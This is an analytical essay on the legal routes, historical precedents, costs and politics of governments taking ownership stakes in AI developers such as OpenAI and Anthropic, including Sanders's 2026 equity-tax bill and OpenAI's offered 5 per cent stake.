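Their argument starts from two claims about the business. One is that serving customers may never be profitable, even leaving aside the cost of training. The accounts that Anthropic published two months later count against this, since the company collected nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. Whether the profits will cover the research is much less clear. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, and OpenAI was still losing money.

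The other claim is that the models are basically commodities, because they perform alike and free ones are only a few months behind. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, had argued the same at greater length in March. He thinks that high valuations came from a circular arrangement in which cloud companies invested in labs that spent the money on those companies' computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are indeed all suppliers, investors, competitors and customers of Anthropic. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter of 2026 and the third, while free models were available, so customers evidently value a lead of a few months. They still bargain over the price, and price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second quarter and the third.

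The commodity claim is also in tension with the rescue. If free models are nearly as good as the two companies' models, the public would lose little when the companies closed, and if they are not, the companies should be able to charge enough to survive. The proposal works best between these two cases, when AI is very useful to the public but competition pushes prices too low for anyone to recover the cost of training. Something like this happened to railway investors in the 1840s. A government might have good reason to pay for training in that situation, though it could do so with grants or contracts as well as by owning a lab.

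Commenters on Schneier and Sanders's essay replied that someone would buy a failed developer's assets, and that businesses could run free models on their own machines. A private buyer does seem likely if only one developer fails. A cloud company that already owned the data centres could take over the model and the staff and keep the service running, much as Microsoft nearly did in 2023. If the whole sector collapsed, the cloud companies might also be short of money, and regulators might not want Google to absorb a competitor.

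Open-weight models are a sound fallback for most everyday work. The failed developer's data centres would still exist, and their owners would be keen to rent them to anyone wanting to run an open-weight model. But many of the best of these models are Chinese, which would rule them out for some government and defence work. Somebody would also have to pay to train the next one, and funding may be harder to find after a crash.

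The split would leave the computing utility with hardly anything to run, because OpenAI and Anthropic own so few data centres. The government would have to buy data centres from Amazon, Oracle and the others, or take over leases on them. Lewis and Offer's argument about patient capital might justify this, but it would be a separate and larger purchase.

A public AI lab that paid civil-service salaries would probably lose leading researchers who had other offers, because the main federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 and they can earn millions elsewhere. The national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders admire mostly avoid this limit. The government owns Los Alamos, for example, but a contractor runs it and employs the scientists. A public AI lab could also use a contractor, but it would then have to pay the high salaries that Schneier and Sanders want to end.

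### Rolls-Royce, 1971–1987

Britain nationalised Rolls-Royce after the cost of developing a new jet engine, the RB211, ruined the company. In 1968 Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply the engine to Lockheed, an American aircraft maker, at a fixed price, and it expected to spend about £65 million on development. The carbon-fibre fan blades broke when engineers tested them by firing dead birds into the engine, so Rolls-Royce had to use titanium instead. By late 1970 the estimated development cost had more than doubled, and the company went into receivership on 4 February 1971.

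Edward Heath's Conservative government had promised not to prop up failing firms, but within two weeks of Rolls-Royce's collapse it got a bill through Parliament to buy the engine business. The Royal Air Force, dozens of foreign air forces and many airlines used Rolls-Royce engines and needed spare parts. Concorde, which Britain was building with France, also depended on the company. The government bought the aircraft, marine and industrial engine businesses from the receiver, who sold the car business to investors in 1973.

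Because the new state company bought from a receiver, it did not inherit the fixed-price contract, and Lockheed had to agree to pay more for each engine. A government that bought a bankrupt AI developer could likewise refuse its computing contracts, whereas one that bought the shares before bankruptcy would take them on. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. Buying after bankruptcy would also bypass the founders' voting control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders is to have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so nobody could outvote it by buying ordinary shares.

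The engine eventually succeeded. Stanley Hooker, a retired Rolls-Royce engineer, returned to lead the work, and the engine entered service in 1972. Later versions powered Boeing's 747 and 757, and the company's present large engines descend from it. The government sold Rolls-Royce in May 1987 for about £1.36 billion and kept a golden share that limited foreign ownership. Prices had risen about fivefold since 1971 and the state had put in much more money over that time, so taxpayers did not necessarily make a profit.

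Rolls-Royce is a better comparison for an AI developer than any railway, because the state was paying for engineers' knowledge and an unfinished product that the armed forces cared about. But once the RB211 worked, Rolls-Royce could sell versions of it for decades and spare parts for even longer. An airline could not change engines as easily as an office can change AI models. The engineers also had fewer employers to choose from, because nobody else in Britain made large jet engines, while a researcher who leaves OpenAI can find another leading lab in the same city.

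## Whether a government could lawfully take an AI developer, and at what price

The United States government can take a private company if Congress passes a law authorising it and the owners are paid what the company is worth. A president who acted without Congress would probably lose in court. At November 2026 prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $3 trillion, more than the federal government borrows in a year and a half.

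### What Congress and the president can do

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The owners of an AI developer could therefore insist on payment, but they probably could not keep the company. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a city take people's houses for a private development, so a court would be unlikely to rule that taking an AI lab served no public use. The Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property, so the government would also have to pay for model weights and unpublished research methods. The government could not force the researchers to work for it, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. The main obstacle is political, because both houses of Congress would have to approve the takeover and the money for it.

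In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills without an act of Congress. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes and had decided against it. Courts now usually follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and smallest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

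A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would therefore look for a statute, and the existing ones fit badly. A 1948 act lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a compulsory military order, in return for a fair rent. A 1934 act lets a president who proclaims a war or the threat of one take control of wire communications, much as Wilson did in 1918. Either act would give the government temporary control rather than ownership. A court would also have to decide whether an AI model counts as "articles or materials" under the 1948 act, or whether a lab counts as a communications facility under the 1934 act.

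The Defense Production Act of 1950 is easier to use but permits less. Officials can make a company accept government contracts and fill them ahead of its other orders, and they can allocate scarce materials. In 2023 the Biden administration also used the act to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The original act also let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953, so a company subject to the act today keeps its shareholders and managers.

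It is unclear whether officials could use the Defense Production Act to demand a product that a developer does not sell, such as a version of its model without safeguards. The act's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, but the government might argue that this version is the same product with different settings. Either way, the act is much better suited to getting computing time and priority service than to deciding what a lab trains next.

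### Buying shares by agreement or from a bankruptcy court

A government can also buy shares from a company that is willing to sell them, as the Trump administration did with the chip maker Intel. It needs legal authority and money for the deal, but it has many ways to press a company to agree. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), an essay on a law professors' blog, lists regulatory pressure, subsidies and export taxes among them. It suggests that stakes obtained this way are open to legal challenge, but are less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation.

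The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how hard such a challenge is. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company in return. AIG's board accepted, but a large shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand shares for a loan, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. Two years later an appeal court dismissed the shareholder's claim, ruling that only AIG could have brought it. So if an AI developer's board agreed to hand over a stake and the company didn't sue, its shareholders might be unable to challenge the deal.

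The government could also buy a failed developer out of bankruptcy, much as Britain bought Rolls-Royce. This can happen quickly. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and by 10 July a new company, 60.8 per cent owned by the US Treasury, had bought its best factories and brands. The Treasury put in about $50 billion, from a fund that Congress had created the year before to rescue banks, and recovered about $39 billion. But the developer has to fail first, a judge must then approve the sale, and a cloud company could outbid the government.

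### A tax payable in shares

A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026 would make large AI companies issue enough new shares to a public fund to give it half of each company. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would be a claim on half as much of the company as before.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the method, defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They call the charge an excise tax that happens to be payable in shares instead of cash. As precedent, they cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay so that young oysters could grow on them. The Court saw the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the professors think shares fit the same description.

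The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the plan is plain confiscation, even if it is called a tax. Otherwise, the government could take a family's house by imposing a tax payable in rights to use land. On this view, letting the owners keep half does not help, because the Supreme Court found a taking even when New York made a landlord give up only a small part of a roof for a cable television box.

A later case also counts against the tax. To keep prices up, the Department of Agriculture used to make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent of it in one year. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking. The government had cited the oyster shells, but Chief Justice Roberts answered that wild oysters had belonged to Maryland, so the packers were giving up shells in return for something they got from the state. Bearer-Friend and Polcz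 make a similar claim about AI when they argue that the models would be worthless without the public's data, but their claim is a moral one, and the public has never had legal title to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The tax's defenders could reply that the government did not defend the raisin programme as a tax, and that new shares are not quite like a crop that growers already own. But the Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population. A tax on doing AI business might escape this rule, but a tax on a company's value might not. On balance, the present Court seems more likely to strike the tax down than to uphold it.

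If the tax is a taking, the government owes compensation whether the rate is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz estimate that the shares it would receive under the bill are worth $7 trillion. A court that ruled this a taking could block the law. If it instead let the government keep the shares and pay for them, the cost would equal nearly four years of federal borrowing.

### How courts value a failing business

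The fullest American guide to valuing a failing business comes from the creation of Conrail. Under the act that set it up, the bankrupt railways would give up their lines in return for Conrail shares and up to $500 million of government-backed bonds. Penn Central's creditors expected the shares to be worth very little. They also objected that the railways had to keep running at a loss while officials drew up the plan.

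In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act because the Tucker Act, an older law, lets people sue the federal government for money the Constitution entitles them to. If the shares and bonds the owners received turned out to be worth less than their railways, the owners could claim the difference in cash, even if that exceeded the spending limit Congress had set.

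A special court then had to decide what a loss-making railway was worth. The Department of Transportation thought that the law allowed only scrap value. Penn Central's trustees argued that even a short shutdown would have been a catastrophe, so the United States would have paid far more than any other buyer. Other owners wanted the court to consider the cost of rebuilding the network, or its "societal value". The presiding judge, Henry Friendly, rejected both the Department's position and the owners' in 1977, in *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306*. He held that the owners were due the scrap value of each property or what buyers other than the United States would have paid for it, whichever was higher. Friendly relied partly on Justice Holmes, who had written in 1910 that the question is "what has the owner lost", not what the taker has gained.

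Under this rule, a government that badly needed a lab for national defence would have to match what Microsoft or Google might offer, but would not have to pay extra because of its need. Friendly also allowed for sales to states and cities, which might have bought commuter lines. He wanted the owners' claims to be consistent with one another, so two railways with parallel lines could not both assume a sale to the same buyer if that buyer needed only one line. Similarly, if several AI developers failed together, they could not all claim the price that Microsoft would pay for a single lab.

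Courts have also ruled that a government may not push down the price of something and then buy it cheaply. Friendly gave the example of Assateague Island, which the federal government wanted for a national seashore. Federal officials encouraged Maryland to block building there, and a court later refused to treat the depressed land prices as decisive. The railways said they had suffered in the same way, because governments had spent more than $450 billion on roads, waterways and airports while regulators held the railways back. Friendly agreed that these policies had done the railways great harm, but did not think the earlier cases covered ordinary regulation and subsidies. An AI developer would have a good claim if officials banned its best model shortly before buying the company, but a much weaker one if years of safety rules had reduced its profits.

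Friendly's rules still left a wide range of possible prices. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a memorandum for President Carter, the government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while Penn Central demanded about $12 billion. Penn Central was unlikely to accept less than $1.36 billion, which it needed to redeem all the securities issued in its reorganisation. The government's lawyers thought a court would probably award more than $1.5 billion. The two sides settled on $1.46 billion at 1976 values, or about $2.1 billion with interest at 8 per cent. By then the Conrail shares were worthless, so the government had to pay in cash. It had been spending about $20 million a year on the case and expected no final ruling before the mid-1980s without a settlement.

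An AI developer might be even harder to value than Penn Central. Penn Central's rails could be priced as scrap, but a failed lab's value would depend on whether its staff stayed and how soon a free model caught up with its own. As in the Grand Trunk arbitration, experts could agree on every past figure and still disagree about whether the business would ever make a profit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would cost

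OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At the next day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), the company would be worth about $1.75 trillion.

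*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation at the same closing price. The $1.5 trillion figure is probably higher because it is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, while the $1.3 trillion counts only existing shares. The table uses the higher figure because a government that took the whole company would have to compensate the people owed shares as well as existing shareholders. The table also rounds American GDP to $32 trillion and a year's federal borrowing to $1.9 trillion.

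| Purchase | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Both, as a share of GDP | Both, as a share of a year's borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $1,250bn | $1,750bn | $3,000bn | 9.4% | 158% |
| 50% | $625bn | $875bn | $1,500bn | 4.7% | 79% |
| 5% | $63bn | $88bn | $150bn | 0.5% | 8% |
| All the shares, after a 90% fall | $125bn | $175bn | $300bn | 0.9% | 16% |

Unlike ordinary spending, a purchase would give the government an asset, but the government would still have to pay interest. At 4.5 per cent, interest on $3 trillion would be $135 billion a year. That is more than the two companies' combined revenue, which was running at $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, before costs. Taxpayers would be relying on years of rapid growth, as the present shareholders are.

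Britain's purchases in the late 1940s were larger relative to its economy. The railways alone cost between 7 and 8 per cent of a year's GDP, and the Labour government's whole programme, including coal, electricity, gas and steel, cost roughly a fifth. Britain gave the owners government stock, so it did not have to raise most of this money from new lenders. The United States could probably do the same, since Friendly ruled that the railways' owners could receive securities, provided that any shortfall in their value was made up in cash. But most of the industries Britain bought already had steady customers and income to help pay the interest on the stock.

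The price would depend heavily on the valuation date. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the close, its value had fallen by about $260 billion, nearly what it would cost to buy both companies if their value fell by 90 per cent. Investors had bought only 980 million shares in the public sale, about 5 per cent of the company, and the price of such a small part is a rough guide to what the whole would fetch. Owners usually expect a premium for giving up control, and a 30 per cent premium would add $900 billion to the cost of both companies.

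If the shares fell by 90 per cent, buying them would be the smaller part of the government's cost. The two companies also have commitments of as much as $1.6 trillion, more than five times the $300 billion in the last row. Unless the government waited for bankruptcy, it would take on whatever commitments the companies could not cancel.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit have no share price of their own. Google uses its lab's models, which run on chips Google designs, in its search engine, office software and cloud business. Before a government could buy the lab, somebody would have to decide which engineers, data and computers belonged to it. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the Sanders bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest of the business. Axios'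 *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the government would then take shares only in the AI part.

Taking one part of a company could cost the government more than that part would sell for. When the government takes a strip of a farm for a road, it pays for the strip and for any fall in the value of the remaining land. Suppose Alphabet, Google's parent, were worth $4 trillion with its AI lab and $3.2 trillion without it, while the lab alone would sell for $500 billion. If a court applied the same rule, Alphabet could claim $800 billion. The government could reduce the claim by promising to keep supplying Google with models, though Google would be a very demanding customer.

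### Shares that do not bring control

Buying Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the government control of the company. According to its prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The co-founders' holding company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else, through a single special share. The founders keep those votes even if they give away their other shares, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in Anthropic. They lose the votes only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Similarly, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

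Congress could get around this by taking the special share and the trust's powers as well. A court would find it hard to price them, since they bring in little or no income but a buyer might pay a great deal for control. Congress could instead take the weights, contracts and other assets and leave the company with the compensation, as it did with Penn Central, which gave up its railway and went on to buy other businesses. A negotiated purchase offers neither option, so the government would need the founders and the trustees to agree. A tax paid in ordinary shares would also leave the government without control unless the law changed the voting rules. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that the Sanders bill guarantees the public fund seats on the board.

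### British and European law

European human-rights law lets governments pay less than full market value. Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 but based the compensation on their value in the six months to February 1974. Consumer prices had risen by more than three-quarters between then and nationalisation. Many of the companies had no listed shares, so the government and the owners had to estimate what their shares would have sold for if listed. Several former owners, including Sir William Lithgow, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

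The court ruled against the applicants in *Lithgow and Others v United Kingdom* (1986). It held that compensation must normally be reasonably related to the property's value, but can be less than full market value when the state pursues an aim such as economic reform. The judges would accept Parliament's choice of method unless it was plainly unreasonable.

The difference could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A law that set compensation at the May valuation would have cut the government's bill by about 45 per cent compared with paying the market price on the first day of trading. An American court would almost certainly make the government pay the rest, but a European court might not.

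The owners of a failed company may receive no compensation. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its support. The valuer concluded that the shares were worthless, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint. The European Convention on Human Rights would also protect Google if Britain tried to nationalise Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But Parliament could not take the American data centres that the lab depends on.

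## What the United States government and its politicians have done

By December 2026 the US government had acquired shares or special rights in about twenty private companies, none of them a leading AI developer. It had influenced the developers through contracts, an executive order and direct pressure. In June it got one of them to restrict a model that the company considered ready for the public. Every plan for public ownership of a developer was still a proposal.

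### Stakes in chip, mining and steel companies

In August 2025 Intel, a loss-making chip maker, was waiting for about $8.9 billion in federal grants. The Trump administration agreed to pay the money only in return for new shares, which gave the government about a tenth of the company. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most questions.

Other companies gave the government shares in return for help. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The Energy Department took 5 per cent of Lithium Americas when it eased the terms of a federal loan. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to nine quantum-computing companies, including IBM, in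 exchange for shares.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the government has stakes in 20 companies, counting golden shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Gioino, who reports the estimate, notes that it is contested. Adam Thierer puts the number at a dozen in an essay for R Street.

The golden share is in U.S. Steel. Trump approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025 on condition that the president could veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which Thierer describes as unprofitable. The administration objected, and the company kept the plant running. Weeks earlier, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said the government did not plan to interfere in the operations of companies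 in which it held a stake (The Washington Times, 2025).

The government owns a tenth of Intel but has little say in its management. It owns no ordinary shares in U.S. Steel, yet it kept one of the company's plants open at the shareholders' expense. A golden share in an AI developer could let a president stop the company from moving its model weights abroad. Depending on the wording, it could also let him stop the company from closing an office because he wanted votes in that state.

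### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, partly for classified work, but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, and to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the Pentagon needed Claude and the second that Claude was unsafe for it to use.

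At the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeal court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. Yet by early June, according to The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

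Hegseth punished Anthropic for refusing his terms, but Anthropic still did not accept them, and another part of the government still wanted its product. A state-owned lab could not have refused for long, but the Pentagon did not need to own one because a competitor was willing to sell. The case for ownership would be much stronger if only one company had a model good enough for the work and that company refused.

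In another response to the dispute, Fortune (2026) argued that Washington should pay for open-source models it could control and audit, instead of renting closed ones whose makers decide what the military may do with them. The armed forces would then have a fallback without the government taking over a developer. But the models would need expensive replacements every few months, so the government would have to keep funding research indefinitely.

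### Early access and the restriction on Claude Fable 5

In late May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on advanced models shortly before Trump was due to sign it. On 2 June he signed a milder one, which asks developers to give the government access to a new model 30 days before its public release so that officials can test it under classified conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that this is voluntary and that the order rejects any system of licences.

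The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access and regular consultation about major launches. AI companies have good reason to comply, because the government buys their models, decides which chips they may export and can speed up or slow down permits for their power supplies.

Later in June the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had prepared for general use. Officials believed somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards, though they gave no details publicly. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

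It is not clear what legal authority the government used. According to The Cairo Review, White House officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvised the decision without establishing who was entitled to make it. The restriction was temporary and left Anthropic's ownership unchanged. Within weeks the government had also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware.

These interventions are soft nationalisation even in the narrow sense, since officials steered specific companies' decisions about specific products. They were quick and cost the Treasury almost nothing, which weakens the argument that a government must own a lab to keep a dangerous model off the market. But because the decisions were improvised, companies had no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Officials also gave weight to a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies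 it but also sells competing models. A licensing law would deal with these faults better than buying the company.

### Sanders's bill to take half of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders published his plan in the New York Times at the start of June and introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

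Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues, as Baig and Annett do, that the public supplied the material for training AI models, and adds that the companies mostly took it without asking or paying. The public would get money, votes and equal representation on each company's board. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use the votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

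Half of the votes is enough to block a company's actions but not to force it to act, so the plan stops just short of full control. The Independent Commission for Democratic AI might also be less independent than its name suggests. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions, including both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office expects his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In June, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion at the prices investors had most recently paid. The remaining $6.1 trillion or so would have to come from other companies, including the AI operations of giants such as Google and Microsoft. Nobody has yet separated those operations from the companies' other businesses or valued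 them.

The promised payment of more than $1,000 a year to every American also depends on optimistic assumptions. The fund would spend 5 per cent of its value, or $350 billion, each year. It could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. That is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 share index paid in dividends in 2024, and more than six times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. If the companies paid dividends of about 1.2 per cent of their value, roughly the recent average for large American companies, each person would get about $250 a year.

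When reporters asked Sanders about unprofitable companies, he answered, "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). Taxpayers would lose no purchase money if the shares fell, unless a court ordered the government to pay for them. But once Congress was spending the dividends on health care and housing, a fall in dividends would force it to find the money elsewhere or cut the programmes. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could change that.

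Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Congress had not passed it by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's "partnership" and OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a public stake to Trump early in 2025. On 5 June 2026, four days after Sanders's article, reporters asked Trump about the idea. He said it could be almost "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He also expected it to make AI more popular. Five days later he said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public.

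The administration had not decided what to do with any shares it received. Munis reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or whether it would vote its shares.

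On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The offer came as Washington was increasingly scrutinising how people might misuse advanced models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and about $63 billion at its November one. Because the companies would donate the shares, Congress would not have to approve any spending, but Fortune (2026) noted that the administration would probably still need Congress's permission to hold them.

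Altman also met Sanders in June and told him that he supported public equity but not a 50 per cent stake. According to Futurism, he had said in March that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". A small donation might help to keep nationalisation unlikely. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, raised the possibility that Altman wanted Trump's friendship or government contracts as well as a fairer division of the gains. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June about funding income support through taxes on AI companies or capital gains, which would raise money without giving the government shares.

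A few members of Congress have also mentioned nationalisation directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have officials draw up options for dealing with a superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Marsha Blackburn used the same words in a draft bill in 2026. Both bills would only require someone to write a plan, and the Cairo Review interprets them as a sign of contingency planning.

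| Proposal | Government's share | Say over decisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes and half the board seats | Introduced in June; not passed |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated; 1–5% under discussion | Not stated | No detailed plan published |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of each leading developer | None reported | No agreement announced |
| Blackburn's draft | Left to later planning | Left to later planning | Not law |

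### The case for public ownership and the replies to it

Ackerman, writing at the end of October 2026, starts from the developers' statements. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Outsiders cannot see what happens inside the labs, so they cannot tell whether the developers are building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to raise the share price. Ackerman thinks a few very rich men should not be in charge either way.

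Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. It would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but the figures only set the point at which regulators could intervene before harm occurs. A company whose product killed ten people could still face lawsuits and prosecution. Ackerman's complaint about secrecy is stronger, but the government could address it by giving inspectors legal powers, without owning the companies. And if the developers are inflating a bubble, a government that bought them now would pay the inflated price.

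*Jacobin* has published articles for and against nationalisation. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly call it unfair for the public to take a share of their companies. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI because it makes skilled labour cheaper, and that nationalisation would not change that. A public fund that depended on AI dividends might gain when companies replaced more of their workers, although a commission with voting power could forgo some of the profit.

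Thierer, a free-market advocate, opposes any government ownership, even a small stake. Like Goldstein and Salib, he thinks that officials who part-own an industry would end up choosing among ideas that only competition can test. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, makes a similar case in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, crediting America's lead in technology to private experiment and restrained regulation. The argument is strong against merging the labs into one state company, but much weaker against a 5 per cent non-voting stake, which would not require anyone to choose research projects. Thierer would probably answer that even small stakes give politicians a way to interfere, and what happened at Granite City supports that view.

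Thierer's evidence on favouritism comes largely from regulation. In the late 1970s President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes. Kahn found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. The airlines were private companies, so the example is at least as strong an argument against regulating AI like a utility as against government ownership. Thierer would accept that, as he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

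Thierer also fears for free speech. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage, and Thierer expects officials to pressure an AI company over its models' answers if the government owns shares in it. Officials evidently don't need shares to apply pressure, since the government owns none of those broadcasters. But a threat to a licence is public and a court can review it, whereas a shareholder can apply the same pressure privately.

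*Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, could "almost support" Sanders' bill as a punishment for executives who frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. But Sacks warns that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a state AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. That danger is greatest if one government-controlled system replaces the competing ones. If the government held a few per cent of several rivals, users who distrusted one company's answers could still check them against another's.

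Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes a position between Sanders and Sacks. *What AI nationalization could really look like* reports that he sees a plausible case for "nationalizing part of the upside", perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, but does not endorse a 50 per cent tax, voting shares or board seats. His approach would meet most of Thierer's and Sacks's objections about control, but it would not give the public the power to stop a dangerous project, which Sanders says is missing from Altman's plan.

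### A government that regulates what it owns

Critics across the political spectrum object that a government with shares in AI developers would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Gioino compares such a government to a referee with money on the game. The Decoder adds that a stake could protect OpenAI from later regulation and give the government a reason to rescue the company with public money, as it did with banks in 2008.

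The federal government already has an interest in every company's profits, because it taxes them at 21 per cent, or $21 of every $100. If a company paid out the remaining $79 as dividends, the 5 per cent stake in Altman's plan would bring the government about $4 more, and the 50 per cent stake in Sanders's about $40 more. Altman's plan would therefore add modestly to an existing conflict of interest, while Sanders's would nearly triple the government's share of the profits.

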